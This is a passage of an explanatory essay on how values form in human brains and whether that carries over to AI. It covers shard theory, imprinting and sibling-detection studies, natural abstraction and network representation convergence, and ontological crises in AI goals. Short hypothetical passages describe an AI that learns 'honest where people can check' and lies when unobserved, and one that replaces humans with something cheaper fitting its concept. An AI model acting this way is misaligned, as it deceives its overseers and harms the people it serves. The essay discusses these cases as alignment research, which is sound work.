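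Byrnes connects the two systems with learned predictors, which he calls *Thought Assessors*. Each predictor forecasts one reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying or getting goosebumps. At first it takes input from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Neurons that help it forecast the reaction keep their connections, and the other connections weaken. Suppose that warmth, touch and a face overhead innately calm the baby. The neurons that represent her mother are active just before she calms down, so the predictor for calming comes to depend on them. Soon her mother's footsteps in the hall are enough to activate the predictor. The steering subsystem receives only a signal that comfort is coming and still has no concept of a mother, but it can reward any thought that produces this signal, including the thought of crawling into the hall.

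Byrnes's account is close to shard theory, and Pope says that he and Turner took an enormous amount from Byrnes. It is also closer to Gao's proposal than one would expect from Gao's argument with Turner. Byrnes's predictors select neurons by what they are active alongside, much as the tree circuit would, except that the examples come from the baby's own life instead of her genes. Whether genes then "access" the concept of a mother depends partly on what "access" means. Ngo complained that some people might call a method roundabout while others call the same method direct specification.

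Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thought Turner had overlooked how many control systems evolved before the cortex. Animals without a cortex already regulated hunger and fled danger. Kulveit argued that when the cortex evolved, it learned partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts were tied to those older systems from the start. For example, just imagining a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that his post should have discussed this, but asked what evidence there was that genes reach abstract concepts this way.

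The evidence for Byrnes's version is suggestive but indirect. Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. If Byrnes is right, those regions should contain elaborate innate circuits. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each with its own compartment in the fly's learning centre, which would suit a brain that trains many predictors separately. Marblestone favours the theory but describes its details as far from validated.

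A computational model from 2012 suggests another way to overcome Turner's obstacle. An innate cue could shape a concept as it forms, without genes having to encode how to find it afterwards. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed that infants have a simple detector for events in which one object makes another move. The object that causes the movement is usually a hand, so the detector supplies labelled examples of hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can find hands and faces can then learn to tell where somebody is looking.

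### Chicks, newborns and siblings

Goslings that met the zoologist Konrad Lorenz soon after hatching followed him as if he were their mother. Biologists call this early attachment *imprinting*, and one commenter under Turner's post used it as his model for how genes can influence learned concepts. An innate circuit in a chick detects something like a large moving object that stays close by, which is nearly always a parent. For a short period, the chick learns what that object looks like in detail. Afterwards it follows its actual parents, and only a very good imitation would fool it. A chick that spends that period near a human or a glider can become attached to that instead.

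Turner denied that imprinting counts against his argument, because the innate circuit responds only to things the senses detect directly. The commenter thought imprinting was a clear case of the genome accessing a learned concept, and that it worked reliably enough when the early surroundings were normal. They agree about what happens in the chick. The innate circuit is so crude that a chick can imprint on a man in boots, but the chick still becomes attached to one particular individual, which its genes don't specify.

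Human babies also start with a rough cue. In experiments since the 1970s, newborns have turned their heads and eyes further to follow a moving drawing of a face than a drawing with the same features scrambled. The cue is little more than an arrangement of dark patches, but in an ordinary home most things that match it are people, so a baby who keeps looking at them has plenty of chances to learn what her own parents look like. The detector may not need to release any reward, because directing her attention could be enough. Another commenter reported a similar change in research on the fear of snakes. More recent work suggests that people pay extra attention to snake-like shapes, which makes them more likely to learn to fear snakes, whereas psychologists used to suppose that the fear itself was innate.

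*The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) is a quantitative study of how people recognize their siblings. The researchers argue that a child can't learn from experience which signs indicate shared genes, because to check them she would already have to know who her relatives were. They conclude that some signs must be innate, and they proposed two. The first is seeing your own mother look after a newborn, who is then very probably your sibling. The second is how many years two children lived together while growing up. A younger child has to rely on the second sign to recognize her older brother, because she can't have seen him as a newborn.

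To measure altruism, the researchers surveyed 154 people aged 16 to 21 about 287 siblings. Participants said how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. The researchers added the two answers together. Other surveys measured disgust at the idea of sexual contact with a sibling, and how wrong people considered incest between other siblings. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the number of years the siblings had lived together. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

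| What participants reported | Without the maternal cue | With the maternal cue |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | .41 | .05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | .38 | −.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, ranked against other acts | .33 | −.10 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, rated (men only) | .24 | −.18 |

How long people had lived with a sibling predicted how they treated and felt about that sibling, but only if they had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby. People who had seen this were highly altruistic toward the sibling however long they had lived together. People who had not seen it needed 14 to 18 years together to reach the same level. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the brain combines the two cues into one estimate of kinship, which governs both generosity and sexual aversion, and that it ignores years together when it has the more reliable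 cue of maternal care.

They also tested a rival explanation, that children who live together longer come from more stable or traditional families. Years lived with a sibling of the opposite sex predicted opposition to incest, but years with a sibling of the same sex did not. Years together also didn't predict how generous people were in general.

A correlation of .41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in altruism. When the researchers counted just one sibling per participant, the two figures for altruism became .43 and .18, so the maternal cue may not cancel the effect of years together as completely as the table suggests. The researchers also inferred the cue from survey answers rather than observing mothers. They counted it as present if a participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother. An older child in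 that position has usually also been told for years to look after the baby, and a survey can't separate the effect of being told from the effect of seeing her mother care for it.

Both cues can mislead. Unrelated children who grow up in the same household or crèche rarely marry each other, and those who do have fewer children and more divorces. Brothers and sisters who grow up apart get neither cue. Among 22 pairs in which a participant had an older step- or adoptive sibling, years together still correlated with altruism at .38, although the participants knew they weren't related by blood. Lieberman and colleagues take this to mean that the innate system overrules belief, but their supplement only partly supports that. Years together predicted disgust and moral opposition better than belief did. Among people with older siblings, however, belief was the better predictor of altruism, with a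 correlation of .29 after controlling for years together, compared with .12 for years together after controlling for belief. Apparently people help both those they grew up with and those they think of as family, which fits the criticism that shard theory leaves out top-down influences.

The maternal cue is also more complex than a detector for moving objects. A child can use it only if she already recognises her mother, and no gene specifies her mother's face. If the cue works as Lieberman and colleagues think, it builds on an attachment that an earlier, cruder cue helped to form. The link between the two cues could work by reward, by search or by prediction, and their data can't show which.

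Some innate detectors respond more strongly to an exaggerated cue than to a realistic one. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, and the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they peck more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Ice cream and pornography have a similar effect on people, and pornography can work even with drawings that only roughly resemble a body. In these cases the innate detector still controls the behavior, so the strongest response goes to whatever excites it most. In an imprinted bird, the behavior is largely controlled by what the bird has learned about its parent. People respond in both ways. A man can get hungry looking at a photograph of a burger, although he knows it is paper. But if his mother is in hospital, a photograph of her looking well won't stop him worrying about her.

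### The objection from heritability

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that shard theory understates the role of genes. He calls the theory a relative of the "blank slate", the view that almost everything in the mind comes from experience. Miller points out that people's values are *heritable*, meaning that some of the differences in values between people in a population are associated with genetic differences. He argues that if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up, but for behavioural traits it tends to rise. He adds that studies of brain structure find genetic influence in every region, including those that are mostly learned according to shard theory.

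Pope was surprised by the comparison with the blank slate. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in any given trait, including values. He said that shard theory is about how genes exert their influence, and that it rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

Byrnes offered an explanation for why heritability rises with age. Suppose a woman called Alice has innate rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she grows up without hearing any. She won't be an authoritarian as a child. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, so she is more likely to have come across those ideas. Heritability then rises because people need time to find the ideas that their innate rewards make appealing. Byrnes admitted that he didn't know what kind of innate reward could make anyone sympathetic to authoritarianism, which is a large gap in the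 example. His general point doesn't depend on filling that gap, because genes can affect a trait indirectly. For example, skill at basketball is partly heritable because height is.

Miller thought the argument from inaccessibility misunderstood evolution. Natural selection keeps genes that build a working brain, and genes can do that without reading anything from the adult brain. Biologists accept that genes code for fingers, even though thousands of genes interact to build one and nobody fully understands the steps. Some jumping spiders have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, which Miller counted as a fear of death built into the body. He thought people who denied that the genome could also encode an abstract fear of death were treating their failure to imagine how as an argument.

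Turner agreed that evolution had made people good at avoiding death. He denied only that genes specify a circuit that fires if and only if somebody is thinking about death. Another commenter explained why the distinction matters. Babies are born with a blink reflex, which genes can build the same way in every child, but they come to want dollar bills later, through a process that involves a great deal of the outside world.

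Heritability doesn't settle which of the three accounts is right, because genetic differences can produce differences in values under all of them. Miller's criticism applies more to the word "crude", which Turner and Pope use for the innate rewards and which Byrnes said he wouldn't have chosen. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. A description that short could be copied, but nobody has one yet.

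Miller also stressed how much development depends on the environment as well as on genes. Lungs grow properly only in air with the right mixture of gases, and a child's brain needs gravity, solid objects and other people to finish developing. An AI developer who copied the innate part would therefore also have to give the AI a suitable environment to develop in.

### Whether "kludge" is the right word

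Gao's word fits the cues themselves well. A chick at first treats any large moving thing as a parent, and sharing a house with someone for fifteen years is an unreliable sign that he is your brother. These cues worked because of what usually surrounded our ancestors, and they fail when somebody changes the surroundings. Better cues also weren't necessary because, as one commenter pointed out, a method that fails in many individuals can still persist if enough of the others have children.

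But Gao also called the human solution naive, and the sibling study gives some reason to doubt that. If Lieberman and colleagues are right, the brain uses the more reliable sign of kinship when it's available and the weaker one when it isn't, which is how an engineer would combine two imperfect sensors. The learning that follows is also specific to a person. A woman who came to love her brother because they shared a house wouldn't accept another man as a replacement, even if he had lived there just as long.

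A crude pointer can also produce a lasting value. An imprinted chick keeps following its parent after the learning period ends. In the survey, people who had seen their mother with the new baby stayed generous towards that sibling even if they had shared a home for only a few years. People with step- and adoptive siblings still responded to how long they had lived together, even though they knew they weren't related by blood. This last result comes from just 22 pairs, and the participants were about 18 years old on average, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasts into middle age. Still, the result suggests that affection can survive learning that the cue behind it was misleading.

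This is good news for the adopted brother, but it would be less welcome to a developer whose system had become attached to the wrong thing. The goslings that followed Lorenz were firmly attached to a human instead of a goose.

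## Whether human concept learning carries over to stronger minds

A gosling can follow Lorenz only if its brain can tell him from other large moving things. Learned values depend on concepts in the same way. A developer who wants an AI to value honesty needs it to have a concept of honesty, with a boundary roughly where ours is. If its nearest concept is "statements nobody will discover to be false", training it to care about that will produce an AI that lies when it expects to get away with it. People mostly learn the same concepts as one another, often from very few examples. Whether a much stronger mind would share them too depends on why people's concepts agree.

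### Learning a word from three dogs

Suppose a father points to a Dalmatian and says "fep". His daughter can't tell whether the word means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. If he then uses it for two more Dalmatians, she will probably decide that it means Dalmatians, although the other meanings still fit everything she has seen. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum found in 2007 that adults and three- and four-year-olds narrow a new word's meaning this way. Tenenbaum had already explained why this makes sense, using what he called the *size principle*.

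The principle assumes that a speaker picks examples at random from the things the word covers. If the word covers a category with $|h|$ members, the probability of any particular series of $n$ examples is $(1/|h|)^n$. For a narrow category $N$ inside a wide category $W$, with all the examples in $N$, the evidence favours the narrow one by

$$\frac{P(\text{examples} \mid N)}{P(\text{examples} \mid W)} = \left(\frac{|W|}{|N|}\right)^n.$$

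Suppose the girl knows 100 dogs, five of which are Dalmatians, so the set of dogs is 20 times as large as the set of Dalmatians. She may also start out thinking that a new word is 50 times more likely to mean "dog" than "Dalmatian", because adults rarely teach small children the names of breeds.

| Dalmatians called "fep" | Evidence for "Dalmatian" over "dog" | Her odds, including her starting belief |
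|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 to 1 for "dog" |
| 1 | 20 | 2.5 to 1 for "dog" |
| 2 | 400 | 8 to 1 for "Dalmatian" |
| 3 | 8,000 | 160 to 1 for "Dalmatian" |

Suppose a child's father points to three Dalmatians in a row and calls each one a "fep". If "fep" meant any dog, three Dalmatians would be a strange coincidence, so the child has reason to favour the narrower meaning. The coincidence would be less strange if the neighbours bred Dalmatians and her father was pointing at whatever passed the window, so the strength of the inference depends on how the teacher picks examples. This could cause trouble for an AI developer, because people can label an answer as honest only when they can check it. A learner that treated the labelled answers as a random sample of honest answers would come to favour the narrower concept "honest where people can check", and more examples of the same kind would make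 it more confident.

The size principle also can't explain why the girl doesn't settle on a category narrower than "Dalmatian". The category made up of just the three dogs she has seen is narrower, and the evidence favours it over "Dalmatian" by $(5/3)^3$, or nearly five to one. There are about $10^{30}$ ways to pick a group from 100 dogs, and she never seriously considers most of them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of finding what a word might refer to before they hear it.

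A well-known 2015 experiment shows how much this earlier work matters. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum wrote a program that learned handwritten characters from one example each. It treated a character as a procedure for drawing it, made of pen strokes and the relations between them. It had already learned from 30 other alphabets how people tend to draw. In the main test, people and programs saw one unfamiliar character and had to find another copy of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People got 4.5% wrong, the program 3.3%, and the best neural network in the comparison 8%. When the program drew new copies of a character, human judges could barely tell them from copies drawn by people.

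Large neural networks have since become good at learning new categories from a few examples, so this ability no longer separates people from machines. But the program's boundaries between characters matched people's because its designers had given it a good model of how human hands draw. Nobody has a comparable model of how people form a concept such as honesty.

### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

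The girl and her father may consider the same few meanings because they both have human brains, in which case an AI might consider quite different ones. But the world itself may lead different capable learners to largely the same high-level concepts. This idea is called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has spent years trying to make it precise.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers what would follow if the natural abstraction hypothesis failed so badly that nobody could faithfully translate human concepts into the terms a powerful AI thinks in. Developers couldn't give the AI human values, or even get it to follow instructions reliably, because it couldn't represent what the instructions mean. If it cared about "humans", it would care about its own version of the concept and might replace us with something that fits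 that version and takes fewer resources to make. Looking inside the network would reveal only rough correlations with human concepts. Corrigibility would also be impossible, unless it happened to be one of the rare concepts that do translate. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world. If the hypothesis is basically right, all these approaches to alignment could work, though none is guaranteed to. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right to reject the hypothesis at about 10–20%.

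Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives conditions under which a translation must exist. Alice and Bob both observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make the same predictions about them. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, which can be thought of as a concept. Alice's concept $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know $\Lambda$, neither part tells you anything more about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
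- **Redundancy:** you can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone, so $H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$, where $H$ measures remaining uncertainty in bits.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed box nearly meets both conditions. You can measure it at either end of the box, and once you know it, observing the molecules at one end gives you almost no further information about those at the other.

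If Alice's concept meets both conditions and Bob's meets the first, Bob's concept contains enough information to work out Alice's. His concept must include whatever the two ends of the box have in common, since otherwise he could still learn something about one end from the other. The two ends share a temperature, so his concept must determine it, however he thinks about gases. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of concept guarantees this. Bob could use the complete state of either end as his concept, because that trivially meets the first condition. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if her concept can be worked out from each end alone.

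The result still holds when there are small errors. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does it again. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, so knowing the first leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the second, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out the majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average.

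The theorem gives neither the length of a translation nor a way to find it. No one has shown that the concepts needed for alignment are natural latents, either. Honesty might be a rough one, since each of an honest man's statements is some evidence about the others. But redundancy fails for a man who tells the truth about everything except his affair, because most of what he says gives no hint that he lies about it.

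Yudkowsky replied to Wentworth that whether an AI would share a human concept depends on the kind of concept. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expected less overlap for concepts about what one can do with things, and least for what he called *reflective* concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. An AI with nothing like effort might sort problems by which of seven methods works on them and have no single notion of easiness. Yudkowsky considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective. Wentworth agreed that many human values are reflective, since people care about their own happiness and pain and want some control over their own futures.

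One participant asked whether two random people should then be dangerously misaligned with each other, since their brains differ too. Another answered that people share roughly the same architecture, so they differ much less from one another than an AI would from any of them. A third expected an AI that had to predict people to represent their values fairly explicitly, because values drive so much of what people do. That is a good reason to expect the AI to have the concepts in some form but, as he said, not to expect it to share the values. Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether current training methods could reliably aim an AI at a concept it already had. Wentworth doubted that they could, and said his hopes mostly didn't depend on those methods.

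### How closely networks match each other and people

Researchers can test part of the hypothesis by comparing how different neural networks represent the same things. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

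In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić traced much of the evidence to a flaw in the measurements. They compared 204 pairs of models, each with one language model and one vision model, on 1,024 captioned pictures. A model turns each picture or caption into a long list of numbers. Bigger models tend to use longer lists, and this alone can make unrelated models look similar. Bigger models also have more layers, and since researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, more layers mean more chances of a lucky match.

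To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Measures of the overall arrangement of points then lost most of their trend. For one common measure, the correlation between the similarity of a pair of networks and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on neighbours, which counts how many of an item's ten closest items are the same in both networks. About 1% would match by chance. More capable models were more similar in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

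*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this understates the agreement. The researchers connected all 1,024 items using links with the shortest possible total length, then counted how many links two networks had in common. The number of shared links also rose with ability, so the agreement isn't confined to close neighbours. Then they gave a shared link less credit the more its length differed between the networks. When a 10% difference removed about 60% of a link's credit, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original level and the link score to 35%. When a 1% difference removed about as much, both fell below 6%.

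The advantage of the more capable models faded as the tests became stricter. This is more informative than the low score on the last test, which is unsurprising given how strict that test is. For many purposes it's enough that a network puts dogs near wolves, but exact distances may matter for borderline cases, such as whether a white lie is closer to tact or to fraud.

Comparisons of neural networks with people often use a database called THINGS. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), it contains 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people, who looked at pictures of three objects at a time, from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out. To score a network, researchers find the two objects it represents as most alike and treat the third as its answer.

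*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that a language model's representations predicted 52.4% of people's choices. Guessing would get a third right, and the best achievable score was about 67.7% because people don't always agree with each other. The model's score was a little over halfway between those two figures. It failed most often when people had chosen by colour, and after that by texture and shape, as one would expect of a system that learned about objects mainly from text.

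*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a more favourable result from Du and colleagues. They had two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, make odd-one-out choices themselves, then reduced each model's choices and the human participants' choices to 66 dimensions. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related". The models' dimensions closely matched the human ones, and also matched activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories, including faces and places.

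Some high scores come partly from the method, because researchers often adjust a network's representations to fit human choices before comparing the two. According to *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), different networks' patterns of similarity across the THINGS objects typically correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5 before such an adjustment, which made them look much more alike. Similarity is also harder to measure than these scores suggest. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that people's judgements of similarity depend on context and direction. For instance, people judged North Korea to be more like China than China is like North Korea. Distances between points can't capture this asymmetry, because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A.

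These results weakly support natural abstraction. The networks learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so they could have picked up human concepts even if the structure of the world doesn't lead every learner to them. The tests mostly used everyday objects and scenes, where even Yudkowsky expects a fair amount of overlap. Agreement on ordinary pictures also doesn't rule out disagreement on inputs designed to fool one side. And the language models that Gröger, You and their colleagues used were far weaker than the best systems of 2026, so the trend they found may not continue.

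### Coins and gases

Gao expected that human concept learning would at some point stop carrying over to stronger minds. In the discussion under *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he argued that people use many concepts because they suit a mind with our limits. We call a coin toss fifty-fifty because we can't predict it any better. A mind that could measure the coin's speed and spin and the air currents around it could predict how it would land, and would have no use for the probability. Other concepts might be useful only to a stronger mind, because they involve more than a person can think about at once or depend on undiscovered regularities. People managed without the concepts of thermodynamics until they found out how much those concepts predict. Gao therefore thought a powerful AI would probably have concepts that seem very weird to us. But he considered natural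 abstraction a serious possibility and said that much of his remaining optimism rested on it.

Whether a stronger mind can drop a concept depends on whether it can recover the details that the concept leaves out. It can for the coin, which is in the air for about a second and obeys fairly simple mechanics. In a gas, molecules collide so often that the slightest error about where they are now soon ruins any prediction of where one of them will be, and more computing power doesn't help much without almost perfect measurements. Without those, a superintelligence would have to start from the temperature, as a chemist does, to predict how fast a particular molecule will be moving in an hour.

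Human concepts probably include some of each kind. It's hard to see how any mind could predict what will happen in a park without something like the concept of a dog, because a dog's parts move together and its puppies are dogs too. Honesty may be more like the probability of heads. We want to know whether a man is honest partly because we can't see what he is thinking, so his record is our best guide to whether to believe him. A mind that could model him in enough detail could predict each of his statements separately.

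Such a mind could still work out what we mean by honesty, and might need to in order to predict us, but it might rarely use the concept in its own thinking. In that case, if shard theory is right, rewarding its honest answers would mostly strengthen whatever it was using instead.

This also affects Wentworth and Lorell's two reasons for expecting different minds to converge. The first is that a natural latent is the smallest summary of everything one part of the world reveals about another, so it suits a system that can pass on only a limited amount of information. That reason gets weaker as the limits ease. The second is that a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs will tend to track whatever many of them agree on. A very capable AI would still have some unreliable inputs, so this reason depends less on the AI being weak.

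### Blind people and physicists

Pope answered Gao that people's concepts already vary a lot, and that this makes little difference to how they treat each other. He said that people blind from birth have no visual concepts, and their reorganised brains should favour somewhat different concepts in general, yet they are no less moral. Learning quantum physics doesn't make people's morality collapse either. Gao didn't see how this contradicted his argument, since the genetic search he had proposed would still work in a brain with slightly different concepts.

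Blind people's concepts also differ less from sighted people's than Pope's argument requires. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* reviews evidence that blind children acquire typical concepts of objects, actions and mental states, and that blind people use the same neural mechanisms as sighted people to make judgements about them. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* that touch may make up for some of what blind people miss. Blind adults usually end up talking even about the visual world much as sighted people do, according to The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision*.

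Colour is the obvious exception, because blind people can't learn it through another sense. The neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza says in BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019) that they know what "red" means "in the same way that you know what justice means", from what they hear and read. In his team's brain scans, blind participants seemed to treat colour concepts much like abstract ones, which fits his view.

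So blind people are better evidence for Wentworth than for Pope. Pope wanted a case in which people's concepts differ but their values don't, and blind people share most of their concepts with sighted people. They are still imperfect evidence for natural abstraction, because blind children can learn much from talking to sighted people, as language models learn from human writing. The concepts that matter most to morality, such as pain or a broken promise, also don't depend much on sight, so a person who understood them but had never seen a colour would have no particular reason to treat others worse.

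Physicists have concepts that most people lack, in addition to the ordinary ones. A physicist who knows that her friend is made of quantum fields still can't use those fields to predict whether he'll be late for dinner. She needs the concept of a friend and what she knows about this one. She has no more computing power than anyone else, so her case can't show what would happen to a mind that could predict him without the concept of a friend.

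## What happens to people's values when their picture of the world changes

The physicist doesn't have to translate her affection for her friend into the language of quantum fields, because she still has the concept of a friend. But if a machine's goal refers to things in its world model, and it replaces that model with a better one built from different things, the goal may no longer refer to anything. Researchers call this an *ontological crisis*. People also revise their picture of the world, sometimes drastically, and mostly go on caring about the same things. How they manage this matters, because only some ways of doing it would also work for a stronger mind.

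### A carbon atom that turns out to have parts

In Arbital's hypothetical example of the problem, programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. They build an AI that can represent only universes of indivisible atoms. In its world model, each carbon atom is a token of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The AI measures the amount of diamond by counting the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens, and it chooses the action that leads to the highest count.

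Then the AI sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. A sensible person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and gives no formula for it, because nobody had proposed one. The AI can't do this because it can't represent a nucleus. The simplest universe it can represent that fits the evidence contains a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the AI's webcam shows. So the AI tries to make diamond in the universe outside that computer. It isn't obvious what it would do to our universe in the attempt.

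Letting the AI represent nuclei wouldn't be enough. If its goal still counted only type-6 tokens, nothing the AI did would change the score of a universe made of quarks. It would therefore choose its actions based only on the tiny chance that it lives in a universe of indivisible atoms, and would behave just like the first AI.

Rebinding also raises questions that nobody had to answer before. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Someone who wanted diamonds before anyone knew about neutrons never had to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to the moral status of chimpanzees, which have many parts of a human mind but not others, such as complex language. A person who has always valued whole human minds has to decide how much the parts matter on their own. Facts about chimpanzee brains are relevant to that decision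 but don't settle it.

A realistic AI would model the world at different levels of detail, using wings to design aircraft and atoms to do chemistry. It would probably run into the problem as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, long before it discovered any new physics. To ask its programmers what they meant, it would first have to find them in its new model, which is the same problem again.

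### Matching old states to new ones

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is an early attempt at a general method. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has a utility for every state of its old model and needs one for every state of its new model.

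De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. A new state then gets the average utility of the old states it maps to. To find $\phi$, he also uses a map in the other direction, here called $\psi$, and chooses the pair that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. In symbols, he minimizes

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi),$$

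where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. $D$ measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and is zero when they match. The first term, for example, translates a new state into old ones, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, translates the prediction back and compares it with what the new model predicts.

Suppose a machine feeds a dog and can hear whether it barks. In the machine's old model, the dog is either hungry (utility 0) or fed (utility 1). Then the machine learns some biology and switches to a model with two levels of blood sugar.

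| Model | State | Chance of barking | State after food | State after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Hungry | 90% | Fed | Hungry |
| Old | Fed | 10% | Fed | Fed |
| New | Low blood sugar | 90% | Normal | Low |
| New | Normal blood sugar | 10% | Normal | Normal |

If $\phi$ maps low blood sugar to "hungry" and normal blood sugar to "fed", every term is zero. If it swaps them, the mismatch in barking alone is $0.9\log_2 9 - 0.1\log_2 9 \approx 2.5$ bits for each state. So normal blood sugar gets a utility of 1, and the machine keeps feeding the dog without having been told how blood sugar relates to hunger.

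Suppose the new model has a third state, in which the dog is starving but somebody has sedated it. The dog rarely barks, and putting food down changes nothing because it doesn't wake up to eat. On every measure de Blanc's method uses, this state resembles "fed" much more than "hungry", so the machine would treat the starving dog much like a fed one. The method compares how states behave, which may have little to do with why anyone cared about them.

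De Blanc tested the method on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The best map from ten runs matched each end to the same end of the old corridor and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent's goal was therefore still to be at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The method requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions, and De Blanc described it as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He suggested finding out how people reinterpret their own values, which is close to what Turner proposed eleven years later.

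### How people get through

In 2012, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model contains coins, sofas and pets, and its goal refers to coins. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The part of the program that computes the robot's goal takes a list of household objects as input, and it crashes because the new model doesn't provide one.

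People who study particle physics keep functioning, and Wei Dai thought this was because they never replace their everyday model of the world with a physical one. They keep a model that contains themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and add rules for when to use physics. A nurse who knows that pain involves signals in nerve cells still thinks of a patient as a person in pain, and doesn't have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. Wei Dai called this "rather clever" because it lets people use new physics without changing their values.

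A child who learns that dogs are made of atoms still loves her dog. She has kept her old concept of a dog, and her love is still attached to it, so the example doesn't show that she has translated her love into a theory of atoms. An AI that kept its old concepts alongside its new ones could keep its values in the same way, but the human example offers no guidance for an AI that stopped using its old concepts.

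Wei Dai expected that people would eventually need a real translation of their values into a new picture of the world. If one person can have a million copies running on computers, or several people can merge into a group mind, it is no longer clear who counts as "myself" and who counts as "other people". A government that gives everyone one vote would have to decide how many votes the million copies get. He thought there might be no principled answer to such questions, in which case some nihilism would be justified.

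Some changes do seem to threaten what people already value. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives losing faith in God as a clear example, since goals that depended on a religious view can suddenly seem pointless. Wei Dai thought this was at most a mild case, because a world of people and matter is just the believer's world with no gods in it. One commenter objected that a believer whose only moral principle was to do what God wants would have no principles left. The reply was that hardly anyone is like that, since most believers also care about their children and neighbours for other reasons and can fall back on those.

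Surveys of people who have left religion support the reply. Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues (2021) compared believers, former believers and people who had never been religious in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. Former believers differed from both other groups, and in a large New Zealand sample they remained relatively likely to do things such as volunteering after they stopped identifying with a religion. The researchers called this *religious residue*. But people choose whether to leave, and those whose values depended most on God may be the least willing to stop believing in him.

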